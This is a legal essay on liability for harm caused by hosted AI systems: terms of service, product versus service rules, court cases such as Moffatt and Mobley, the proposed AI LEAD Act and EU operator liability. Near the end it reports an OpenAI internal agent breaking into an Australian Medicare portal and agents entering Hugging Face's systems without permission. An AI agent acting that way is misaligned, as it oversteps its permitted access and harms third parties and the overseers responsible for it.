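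An older law, the 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts, covers some of these gaps. It applies to standard terms that the consumer had no chance to negotiate. Such a term is unfair, and does not bind the consumer, if it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment, contrary to good faith. The directive lists terms that may be unfair. They include terms that exclude or limit a company's liability when its act or omission kills or injures a consumer, and terms that hinder legal action, for instance by forcing the consumer into arbitration that falls outside the usual legal rules.

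This law covers services as well as goods, so it still protects European consumers if a court decides that a chatbot is a service. A clause making an individual pay a large company's legal costs also looks open to challenge, though the list doesn't mention it, so a court would have to apply the general test.

Providers have adapted their contracts for Europe. OpenAI has separate terms for people living in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A parallel version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) makes Anthropic Ireland the contracting company, and European business customers also contract with Anthropic Ireland under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*.

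Even the American versions apply only as far as the law allows, and both companies acknowledge that some places restrict such limits. This makes the clauses harder to attack as a whole, and it leaves users to work out which parts apply to them. Someone with a strong claim may believe the $100 cap and never call a lawyer.

### Why calling AI a service helps the provider

Section 18 protects people hurt by defective products. But if hosted AI is a service, an injured user generally has to prove negligence, and American courts are more willing to let people waive negligence claims in advance. Gyms and ski resorts routinely rely on such waivers.

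In *Westlye v. Look Sports* (1993), a California case, a skier alleged that his rented bindings had failed to release when he fell. He had signed a rental form accepting the equipment "as is" and agreeing not to hold the shop responsible for injuries. The appeal court held that the form could bar his negligence claim against the shop but not his strict product liability claim, which depended on the equipment being a product.

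The law also limits waivers for services. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a charitable hospital had made a patient sign a release before admitting him. The California Supreme Court held the release invalid because it affected the public interest. The court considered, among other things, whether the service is suitable for public regulation, whether it is a practical necessity for some members of the public, and whether the company offers it to anyone who qualifies. It also considered whether the company uses a standard contract without letting customers pay more for protection against negligence, and whether customers place themselves under the company's control.

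A general chatbot has some of these features. Anyone old enough can sign up, and the contract is standard. Users who pay more get a higher liability cap, but only up to the amount of their recent payments, and neither company's consumer terms let them pay extra for full protection against negligence. It is less clear that a chatbot is a practical necessity, or that its users are under the provider's control as a hospital patient is. The argument seems much stronger for a system that gives medical or psychological help than for one that edits emails. California courts also won't enforce a release from gross negligence, which is an extreme departure from reasonable care, so a provider that ignored repeated reports of a dangerous fault could not rely on its terms to avoid liability.

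The service label also makes it harder for users to rely on warranty rules, because the Uniform Commercial Code's sales rules apply to goods. Fortnow and Kim note that a provider can weaken a user's position further by describing its software as licensed instead of sold. Courts can apply the Code by analogy, as some did with leases, but they don't have to.

Fortnow and Kim describe a "contracts trap", in which companies release a technology before legislators have regulated it and use standard terms to remove the protection that the general law would have given. They propose that courts refuse to enforce such terms for AI until the industry has its own regulations. Their account fits warranties and financial losses well, but it overstates the point in saying that standard terms have "erased" the protection of product liability law, because *Henningsen* and section 18 still limit such terms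 if the system is a product. The proposed AI LEAD Act would restrict waivers by statute.

### Where the terms hold up

Terms of service are most effective at shifting the loss to the user when the user has lost only money. Strict product liability doesn't normally cover pure financial loss, and negligence often doesn't either, so the contract may be the user's only route to compensation. But the contract contains no promise of accuracy, excludes lost profits and caps the provider's liability. Someone who loses $30,000 because ChatGPT misread a tax rule will probably recover very little from OpenAI.

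There is a reasonable case for letting terms of service shift the loss to the user. The provider can't tell whether a calculation is for a school exercise or a large investment, but the user can, and can pay an accountant when a lot is at stake. Without a cap on liability, a provider might have to charge everyone for the risks that a few people take. This argument is much weaker for bodily injury, because people can't limit in advance how much of their health they risk on an answer, as they can with money.

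Business customers also have less protection. Courts expect them to read the contract, compare suppliers and buy insurance. The OpenAI Services Agreement caps both sides' liability, with exceptions that include gross negligence and each side's duty to indemnify the other. A business that builds its own application on OpenAI's models could therefore face unlimited liability for claims about the application. Anthropic's 2024 commercial terms, since replaced, applied their cap even to "strict product liability", evidently because Anthropic thought a court might one day call its service a product. Such a clause may determine what Anthropic owes its customer, but it has no effect on a claim by an injured member of the public.

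Clauses about where to sue hold up even in injury cases. American courts enforce arbitration clauses under a federal law that overrides conflicting state rules. West Virginia's highest court refused on public policy grounds to enforce clauses that nursing homes used to send claims over patients' deaths to arbitration. In *Marmet Health Care Center v. Brown* (2012), the US Supreme Court held that a state may not exempt a whole category of claims from arbitration in this way. A provider may therefore be unable to cap what it owes an injured user but still able to keep the claim away from a jury.

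An arbitrator should apply the same law as a court, including the rule in section 18. But arbitration is largely private, allows very little appeal, and sets no precedent. Under OpenAI's terms, a user must first try to settle the dispute informally for 60 days. If 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration company handles them in batches of up to 50. The ban on class actions probably matters most for small losses, because few people would arbitrate over $40. However, OpenAI does let users take individual claims to a small claims court.

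Anthropic's consumer terms have no arbitration clause, so users can sue in court. But they have to do so in San Francisco, which makes it hard for someone in Maine to pursue a modest claim.

Finally, warnings can help a provider even if the rest of the contract fails. The Hangzhou court counted the notices on the chatbot's screens and in its user agreement towards reasonable care. A judge in the US state of Georgia reached a similar conclusion in May 2025 in *Walters v. OpenAI*, the nearest thing to a test of an AI provider's disclaimers. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim, found it was wrong and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

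The judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had shown him warnings about its limits, and OpenAI had said in its terms that it could be wrong. The judge also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, and mentioned its efforts to reduce errors and warn users. Walters had suffered no damages, so he would have lost even without the warnings.

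Walters had not agreed to OpenAI's terms for this conversation, so they could not bind him as a contract. They still weakened his claim because they affected how the journalist understood the output. That reasoning suits defamation, where the harm depends on what a reader believes. It helps a provider less when someone has taken a dangerous dose of medicine, because a general statement that answers may be inaccurate doesn't identify which answer is dangerous. Under the Restatement (Third), a warning is also no substitute for a safer design that the company could reasonably have used. If a provider could have made its system ask about kidney disease before suggesting a dose, telling users in the terms to check the output would probably not excuse the omission.

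## Who pays when a business builds on another company's hosted AI?

The business that dealt with the injured person usually pays first. It can then try to recover the money from the AI provider, but their contract often limits that claim to about a year's fees. The injured person may also be able to sue the provider directly, and a cap in the contract between the two companies does not reduce that claim.

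### The airline that blamed its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. A chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied for the refund within a week. Air Canada refused, although one of its staff admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

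In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

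Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss as a result. This kind of negligence claim can cover a purely financial loss. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada also cited its contract terms but did not produce them, so he did not have to decide whether a disclaimer would have protected the airline. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

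*Moffatt* applied a demanding standard of care. Rivers held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but he did not say what reasonable care would have involved. This is less of a problem for an airline, which can check the chatbot's answers against its own fare rules, than for a clinic with no simple way to check a dosing model.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, and Rivers did not discuss whether another company had supplied it, which Moffatt didn't need to know. If there was a supplier, the airline would have had to pursue it separately, under whatever contract they had. Small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts, but it is hard to dispute the main point that a company should be responsible for what a chatbot on its own website tells customers.

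### Suing the vendor instead

Derek Mobley sued Workday, which provides hosted recruitment software to employers by subscription, rather than any of the businesses that turned him down. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m., which suggests no person had read it.

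Federal laws against discrimination at work apply to employers, and define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a software vendor can be an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. Workday's tools allegedly recommend some candidates and reject others. A spreadsheet company would not become an agent if an employer used its software to sort applicants by birth date and then discarded those over 40, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

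Judge Lin was worried about a gap in the law. She asked Workday to imagine a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using it would not know, so they would not be liable for intentional discrimination. Unless the vendor counted as their agent, it seemed that nobody would be liable for it.

The judge dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate. She also rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent.

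*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) defends the agency theory against the objection that employers cannot inspect or direct Workday's algorithms. An agent normally acts under the control of the person it represents. Chang replies that a right of control is enough, even if rarely used, and that employers keep this right because they can end the contract, switch features off or override a result.

This reply is in some tension with Judge Lin's reasoning. She allowed a separate claim against Workday partly because its customers did not seem to control it tightly. So the employer needs enough control to make the vendor its agent, but not so much that suing the employer alone would be sufficient. Outside recruiters and benefits administrators are in a similar position, so both conditions can be met, but Workday can argue that its customers have either too little control or too much.

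Judge Lin's reasoning does not depend on Workday keeping its software rather than selling it. She discussed an older case in which a company that calculated retirement benefits was liable under the discrimination laws for using tables that favoured men. She thought it would be wrong for such a company to escape liability by selling the employer an automated system instead of doing the calculations itself. Chang would exempt a developer that publishes an open-weight model if an employer runs it alone, because the employer has delegated nothing to the developer. Both positions can be right, because the employer in Judge Lin's example relied on the seller to do a particular job, while the publisher of an open model may not know the employer exists.

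Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have similarly defined an employer's agent to include anyone who performs one of the employer's traditional functions on its behalf, including through an automated decision system.

### Where Mobley's case stands

In May 2025, Judge Lin allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of a nationwide group that applicants over 40 could choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the test for this preliminary step a "low bar". More than 15,000 people have joined.

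In June 2026 she mostly refused another request to dismiss the case. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law did not protect people outside the state applying for jobs elsewhere. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she held that the law could apply because Workday had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She also let the applicants argue that the software penalises signs of disability, such as gaps in employment history.

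Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in the latest ruling, in early July, the court refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law. A month earlier, the court had held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, so applicants have to prove that the software is biased without seeing the results of Workday's own tests.

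On 10 November, Workday asked the judge to refuse to certify broader classes and to break up the age group. Workday describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they ...", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It says each customer switches on and configures the features, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says the applicants report the same results from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. Workday denies discriminating, and no court has found that it did.

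### The landlord's criteria

*Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic* shows how a vendor can win by arguing that its customer made the decision. Carmen Arroyo wanted her disabled son, Mikhail, to move in with her. The landlord checked his criminal history with CoreLogic's screening platform, and the application failed. According to Orrick's *Second Circuit finds no Fair Housing Act liability* (2026), the platform identified records using criteria the landlord chose.

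Arroyo and the Center, a civil rights group, sued CoreLogic for housing discrimination. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that in 2019 the trial court rejected CoreLogic's argument that its customers had exclusive control over the criteria. The court thought a vendor had a duty not to sell a product that could cause customers to break housing law, knowingly or not. But after a long trial, CoreLogic won on the discrimination claims.

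The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit decided the appeal, *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2026), on 20 February 2026. It held that CoreLogic had not caused the denial of housing. A legal blog post, *No disparate impact liability against third-party criminal screening company servicing apartment building* (2026), explains that giving the landlord a report on the applicant's record was not enough. The court also held that the Center had no standing to sue, and it reversed a separate ruling under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on background reports.

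According to MLex's *CoreLogic beats US claims over algorithmic report on appeal* (2026), the judges disagreed with the trial court's view that the Fair Housing Act excludes certain types of defendant. A screening company could therefore still be liable if its software did make the housing decision.

*CoreLogic* and *Mobley* are consistent on this point, because the landlord set the criteria for CoreLogic's search, while Workday's software allegedly applies its own. But *CoreLogic* was decided after a full trial, and Mobley has so far had to show only that his allegations are plausible. If the evidence shows that recruiters made their own choices, Workday will look much more like CoreLogic. Chang suggests asking how often recruiters override a recommendation. If they almost never do, a recommendation to reject has the same effect as an automatic rejection, even if a person formally approves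 it.

Neither case decides who pays for a physical injury, because both depend on discrimination statutes. But a provider can make the same argument about causation in a negligence case if a doctor or another professional made the final decision. Some courts have found that a supplier owes a duty to its customer's customers. The IAPP reports that after a large data breach at the hotel company Marriott, a federal judge held that the IT contractor Accenture owed its own duty of care to Marriott's guests. Accenture's long and close involvement in running the compromised security systems was a significant factor, and a provider that runs its own hosted system is at least as closely involved.

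### How the contract divides the bill

Contracts between businesses tend to leave most of the loss with the deployer. National Law Review's *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (2025) cites an unnamed study as finding that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability and only 17% promise that their product complies with regulations. According to the article, vendors' contracts also routinely require customers to cover claims against the vendor and limit customers' right to audit the system. A retailer could then be liable for a biased hiring tool that it wasn't allowed to examine, and might have to pay the vendor's legal costs too.

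The article doesn't explain how the study chose its vendors, so the percentages should be treated with caution, but the general pattern matches OpenAI's business terms.

Lawyers often propose that each party should bear the risks it controls. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* applies this principle to contractors that use AI to produce work for a client, such as software code or a financial model. The contractor would be responsible for how it made the work, including its choice of model and its testing. The client would be responsible for the data it supplied, any changes it made afterwards, and decisions it made without the human review the parties had agreed on. For example, the contractor would be liable for a security flaw in the code it delivered, but not for one the client introduced by altering the code.

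The main argument for this rule is that it puts the cost of harm on the company that can prevent it. A deployer can't retrain a hosted model or restore an earlier version, so making the deployer pay for the model's faults does little to correct them. The same argument supports limiting the provider's liability, because the provider can't see the patient or stop a nurse from entering the wrong weight. Morgan Lewis warns that a vendor responsible for every consequence would become an insurer of decisions it does not control.

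However, control is often shared, and the rule doesn't cover how to divide a loss when the model gives a bad answer and an employee misses it. Requiring human review can also shift nearly all the risk to the customer, even if few people could have spotted the mistake. The law firm itself notes that broad disclaimers remain common for standardised AI products, though customers increasingly resist them where AI performs important business functions. A small business with an ordinary subscription has little chance of negotiating better terms.

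Liability caps may help keep fees low. They determine which company, or which company's insurer, has to pay for an injury, but they don't reduce the size of the injury.

### A clinic and a $900,000 injury

Suppose a clinic pays $2,000 a month for a hosted tool that recommends drug doses. The provider's terms cap damages at twelve months' fees. An update introduces an error, the tool recommends far too high a dose, and a nurse gives it. The patient is injured, and the damages come to $900,000.

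The patient sues the clinic and proves that the nurse should have noticed the mistake. The clinic pays $900,000 and claims it back from the provider. If the cap holds, the clinic recovers only a year's fees (12 × $2,000 = $24,000) and bears the remaining $876,000, or about 97% of the loss. Even with a cap of five years' fees, it would still bear $780,000.

If the patient sues the provider directly and wins, the provider owes the full $900,000 because the patient never agreed to the cap. The provider may then seek reimbursement from the clinic under an indemnity clause. If that clause is enforceable and uncapped, the clinic bears all $900,000, more than if the patient had sued the clinic. In California, the clinic could cite *Price v. Shell*, where a general indemnity clause did not shift strict liability for a defective product.

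A jury might also divide the fault. If it held the provider 60% responsible and the clinic 40%, and state law made each pay only its own share, the provider would owe the patient $540,000 and the clinic $360,000. An indemnity clause could then shift the provider's share to the clinic.

Suppose the clinic had bought a copy of the tool outright for $72,000, the price of three years' subscription, and run it on its own computer. If the sales contract capped damages at the price, the clinic would recover $72,000 and bear the other $828,000. Without a cap, it might recover everything by proving that the seller had broken a warranty. The patient could still sue the maker for the full amount over an error that was in the tool when the clinic received it.

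The purchase would change the result most if the clinic had caused the error, for example by editing the dosing tables. The clinic would then probably bear the whole loss. The table excludes legal costs and insurance, and its results hold only if each claim succeeds.

| Situation | Clinic bears | AI company bears |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted tool; patient sues clinic; cap holds | $876,000 | $24,000 |
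| Hosted tool; patient sues provider; no indemnity clause | $0 | $900,000 |
| Hosted tool; patient sues provider; clinic must indemnify it | $900,000 | $0 |
| Bought tool; patient sues clinic; damages capped at the price | $828,000 | $72,000 |
| Bought tool; patient sues clinic; no cap | $0 | $900,000 |
| Bought tool; patient sues maker over an error present at delivery | $0 | $900,000 |
| Bought tool; clinic's own changes caused the error | $900,000 | $0 |

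Buying the tool instead of subscribing to it saves the clinic $48,000 if both contracts have a cap. The choice of defendant and the wording of the indemnity clause can each change who pays nearly all of the $900,000.

The table leaves out the patient, who may also bear the loss. If the nurse could not reasonably have noticed the error, the clinic was not negligent and owes nothing. The patient can then claim only against the provider. If the court considers the hosted tool a service and the provider also took reasonable care, the patient gets nothing. The patient would have a better chance in the EU, because the hospital illustration suggests that such a tool is a product in a claim against its maker.

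The provider may itself rely on another company's model. Suppose it built its dosing tool on a developer's general-purpose model, for which it pays $10,000 a month under a similar liability cap. If a fault in that model means the provider has to pay the patient $900,000, it can recover only $120,000 from the developer and must bear the other $780,000. Each cap limits what a company can recover from its supplier, so the loss tends to stay with whichever company the patient sued.

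Making the clinic pay is an inefficient way to insure against injuries. A provider with 1,000 clinics as customers could cover a $900,000 injury by charging each an extra $75 a month for a year. A clinic can buy insurance too, but its insurer may know very little about how the model works or when it last changed.

### What the AI LEAD Act would change

US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937) in 2025 to create a federal product liability law for AI. It would settle whether AI is a product or a service by treating every AI system as a product, including any software that uses algorithms to make or assist predictions, recommendations or decisions. It would also cover financial and reputational harm, which strict product liability normally excludes.

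A *developer* is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system, for their own use or someone else's. A *deployer* is anyone who uses or operates one, whether for themselves or for someone else. A developer can also be a deployer. The provider of the dosing tool would be both, and the clinic would be a deployer.

Read literally, the word "owns" in the bill's definition of a developer would make the clinic a developer if it bought the tool outright, but not if it subscribed. Under the bill, a deployer that licenses a system is not liable solely for owning or using it, but a buyer may not be licensing anything. The drafters probably had in mind companies that own a system and offer it to others, and a court might well read the definition that way. As written, though, the bill would make title matter more than it did in *Cintrone* or *Price*.

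Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express promises, and strictly liable for a system in an unreasonably dangerous defective condition. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it in a way that caused the harm.

A deployer could also be liable for whatever the developer would have owed the injured person if the developer is insolvent, beyond the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. If the developer is in court and able to pay, and the deployer has done nothing to make itself liable, the judge must dismiss the deployer from the case on request. The clinic could therefore be dismissed from a lawsuit under the bill if its provider was a solvent American company, though the patient could presumably still sue the clinic for malpractice under state law.

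This rule is good for patients, who, unlike Amazon's customers, would not have to pursue a foreign company. It is harder on deployers. A clinic held liable in a developer's place could claim its money back, including legal fees, but only from a company that had already proved insolvent or out of reach. Foreign developers would have to appoint a US agent to receive legal documents, which might help a little. The rule would give clinics a strong reason to check a provider's finances before subscribing.

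The bill would also ban contract terms that waive rights, rule out a forum or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm caused by an AI system. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, confirms that the ban covers contracts with deployers as well as consumers. The ban would probably apply to terms that bar class actions and might apply to those that require arbitration.

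The bill's effect on the clinic's $24,000 cap is less certain, because the bill doesn't define "unreasonably". The clinic could point out that the cap covers less than 3% of the loss, and the provider could reply that such caps are normal between businesses. The bill also doesn't mention clauses that require a deployer to reimburse the developer. A court might consider these clauses an unreasonable limit on the developer's liability, since they have much the same effect, but Congress could easily have mentioned them explicitly.

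The bill's timing rules seem to assume that the product has been handed over. Strict liability requires that the system was defective "at the time of sale or distribution", and a claimant who alleges a defective design must prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk at that time. A failure-to-warn claim depends on what the developer knew or should have foreseen when the product "left the developer's control". The definition of a substantial modification refers to the same moment.

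The clinic's provider never sold its tool and still controls it. For strict liability, a court could treat the faulty update as a new distribution, as it could under the existing American rule. The bill's warning rule is harder to apply, because the patient must prove what the provider knew when the tool left its control, which hasn't happened. The provider could argue that the patient therefore can't meet the test. The better reading is that the duty to warn lasts as long as the provider's control, but the bill lacks the EU Directive's express rule for manufacturers that keep control.

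The bill's sponsors introduced it on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee the same day. The committee does not appear to have voted on it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so it has almost no chance of becoming law in its present form. Durbin is retiring from the Senate then, but Hawley could reintroduce the bill with a new Democratic partner, and bipartisan support would help. If Congress passed a new version with the same effective-date rule, it would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even over an earlier injury.

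## If the provider keeps the system, should it answer as owner or operator?

There is a better case for holding a provider liable as an operator than as an owner. The law seldom makes people pay for harm merely because they own the thing that caused it, but it more often makes them pay for harm caused by dangerous things they keep or run, even if they were careful. European advisers and politicians proposed a rule of this kind for AI in 2019 and 2020, but it never became law. The question became more pressing in 2026, when agents that AI companies were running for their own purposes broke into other organisations' computers.

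### Strong ownership, weak liability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum observed that the computer industry was strengthening its property rights while avoiding liability for harm. She called this "ownership without liability" and listed it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were the number of people who work on a system, the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable, and the temptation to blame the computer.

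Nissenbaum later helped restate the argument for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes how software companies carried their disclaimers over from shrink-wrapped boxes to click-through terms of service. It adds that suppliers use trade secrecy to keep out independent auditors, and that manufacturers sometimes scapegoat the human user. Its example of scapegoating is Tesla's response to accidents involving its Autopilot driving system.

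A provider of hosted AI keeps the working copy of the system as well as the rights to it, whereas a software customer in 1996 at least had the disk.

Cooper and colleagues present these as broad patterns, not as an analysis of property law. They propose strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, and that isn't always the owner. In *Nath*, the leasing company owned the wire-stripping machine but had never seen it. The argument for liability rests on a company's control of a system and its profit from it, and ownership may be good evidence of both.

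### How the law treats keepers and operators

In the classic English case, *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner had a reservoir built on his land, and the water burst through old mine workings into a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but he had to pay for the damage. The judges reasoned that someone who brings a dangerous thing onto their land for their own purposes must keep it there at their own risk.

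Later rules of this kind often distinguish the keeper from the owner. In Germany, the keeper of a car is liable for injuries the car causes, even without proof of fault. The keeper is the person who uses the car on their own account and decides when it runs, so a driver with a long lease is usually the keeper even though the leasing company owns the car.

Britain's Civil Aviation Act 1982 makes an aircraft's owner strictly liable for damage to people and property on the ground. The hirer becomes liable instead only if the owner hires the aircraft out for more than 14 days and supplies none of the crew.

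American law also limits owners' liability. Since 2005 a federal statute, the Graves Amendment, has protected car rental companies from being held liable for their customers' crashes merely because they own the cars. They can still be liable for their own negligence.

A hosted AI system resembles the aircraft with the owner's crew. The customer chooses the task, but the provider supplies everything needed to carry it out and can cut off access at any time. The comparison supports strict liability only if the system is dangerous enough. American courts reserve strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting, which remain very risky despite reasonable care and which few people carry out. A chatbot that helps people write letters doesn't meet that test. An agent that can log in to other people's systems more plausibly meets it, but may stop doing so if such agents become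 common.

### Europe's frontend and backend operators

In 2019 an expert group that the European Commission had set up recommended strict liability for operators of some AI systems, such as robots that move around in public places. It defined an operator as the person who controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from it. The group thought that there might be two:

- the *frontend operator*, who mainly decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it
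- the *backend operator*, who continuously defines its features and provides essential support.

The experts would have made whichever of them had more control strictly liable. They expected this to be the backend operator more often as systems came to depend more on the backend.

The European Parliament adopted the two terms in an October 2020 resolution with a draft regulation attached. The Parliament compared an operator to the owner of a car. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. They could not escape liability by proving they had been careful or that the AI had acted autonomously. For other systems, an operator would be liable unless it proved it was not at fault. The draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain other losses. It also voided any agreement with the injured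 person that limited their rights under the regulation, so a provider could not have relied on its terms of service.

Suppose a shop uses delivery robots that a software company guides from its own servers, and one of them knocks over a pedestrian, causing €600,000 of harm. If the robots were on the high-risk list, the shop would be the frontend operator and the software company the backend operator. Unlike the experts, the Parliament would have let the pedestrian claim the whole €600,000 from either company. The companies would then divide the bill according to how much control each had. If the software company had two-thirds of the control, it would end up paying €400,000.

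The Parliament's draft had two weaknesses for hosted AI. First, a backend operator that had also made the system, as many AI providers have, would generally have been liable under the product liability rules instead, which require a defect. Second, the definition of a frontend operator was so broad that it might have covered an ordinary person who gave a task to a hosted agent, since that person has some control over the risk and benefits from the result.

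Only the Commission can propose EU legislation of this kind, so the resolution was in effect a request. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a much milder AI Liability Directive. It would have kept negligence as the basis of liability but helped claimants obtain evidence and prove that the company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission deferred strict liability to a review planned for five years after the rules took effect. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw even this proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

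Part of the idea survives in the 2024 Directive, where a manufacturer that keeps control of a product remains responsible for its updates, which covers much of what the backend operator does. But the injured person must still show that the product was defective, whereas a victim of the delivery robot would have had to show only that the robot caused the harm.

### A car sold to its driver and a robotaxi

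Self-driving cars allow a direct comparison because a company can either sell the car or keep it and sell rides. Suppose one hits a pedestrian in Leeds while driving itself. The woman inside could be behind the wheel of a car she bought or a passenger in a robotaxi. Two British statutes apply. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 deals with compensation, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals mainly with safety regulation and criminal responsibility.

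| | Car she bought | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds title | The woman | Usually the company that runs the fleet |
| Who answers to the regulator for how the car drives | The "authorised self-driving entity", probably the maker or software developer | The same kind of company |
| Who deals with problems during the journey | The woman, if the car asks her to take over | A licensed operator |
| Who arranges the insurance | The woman | The company that runs the fleet |
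| Who pays the pedestrian first | The insurer | The insurer |

The pedestrian doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer pays and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. If the woman had failed to install an update that she knew was critical to safety, the insurer might be able to recover the money from her, whereas a robotaxi passenger has no updates to install.

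Under the 2024 Act, the authorised entity must ensure that the car continues to meet the legal standard for driving itself, even after the car is sold. The woman has immunity from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but she is still responsible for matters such as insurance. The government did not plan to bring the whole Act into force until the second half of 2027.

The law gives less protection to someone whose car only assists them. In August 2025, a Miami jury assigned two-thirds of the blame for a fatal crash to a Tesla driver who had looked down for a dropped phone while using Autopilot, and one-third to Tesla. The jury also awarded punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to more than $200 million.

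The robotaxi is the closer match for a hosted agent, because the customer names a goal and the company's system works out how to reach it. Under the European Law Institute's scheme, a provider that resembles a taxi company may be performing a service, which makes a product liability claim harder, but under operator liability the same resemblance is a reason to make the provider pay.

British law can treat buying a car and riding in someone else's the same way largely because car insurance is compulsory. AI providers have no general duty to insure against harm to strangers, so a similar rule for hosted agents would work only if insurance were compulsory or the provider had enough money to pay for the harm.

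### An agent with no customer

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an online portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved both public and non-public data, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information.

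OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency noticed the email the next day.

No customer had chosen the task, and nobody at Services Australia had accepted OpenAI's terms. OpenAI had developed the agent, owned it and was running it for its own purposes, so it was both owner and operator. Existing law still doesn't clearly make it liable. *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (Information Age, 2026) quotes the lawyer Blaine Hattie, who pointed out that an AI agent "has no legal personality" and so cannot have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company that deployed the agent had the necessary intent or knowledge, which Hattie thought would be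 very difficult if the company had not directed or foreseen what the agent did.

Civil law has gaps too. American strict product liability applies to companies that sell or otherwise distribute a product, and OpenAI had not distributed this agent to anyone. *Rylands* seems a closer fit, since something escaped from where its owner was keeping it, but Australia's highest court absorbed that rule into the law of negligence in *Burnie Port Authority v. General Jones* (1994). Services Australia would therefore probably have to prove carelessness, which might not be hard. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said that OpenAI could have prevented the breach by disconnecting its computer from the internet. However, Services Australia's losses seem to be mainly the cost of investigating and repairing the portal, and courts are cautious about awarding damages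 in negligence for purely financial loss.

Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said there would be legal consequences and set up a taskforce. The AI legislation the government plans for 2027 may require companies to report such incidents.

An American group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, has taken a different approach. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that it sued OpenAI in California on 29 September under the state's computer-access law. In July, OpenAI agents had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without permission. The group wants a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems, and has not asked for damages. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

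### Who "accesses" a computer when an agent does?

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on an agent that did have a customer. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity not to let its AI products use Amazon's store. When the assistant used the store anyway, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March a trial judge temporarily barred the assistant from customers' Amazon accounts.

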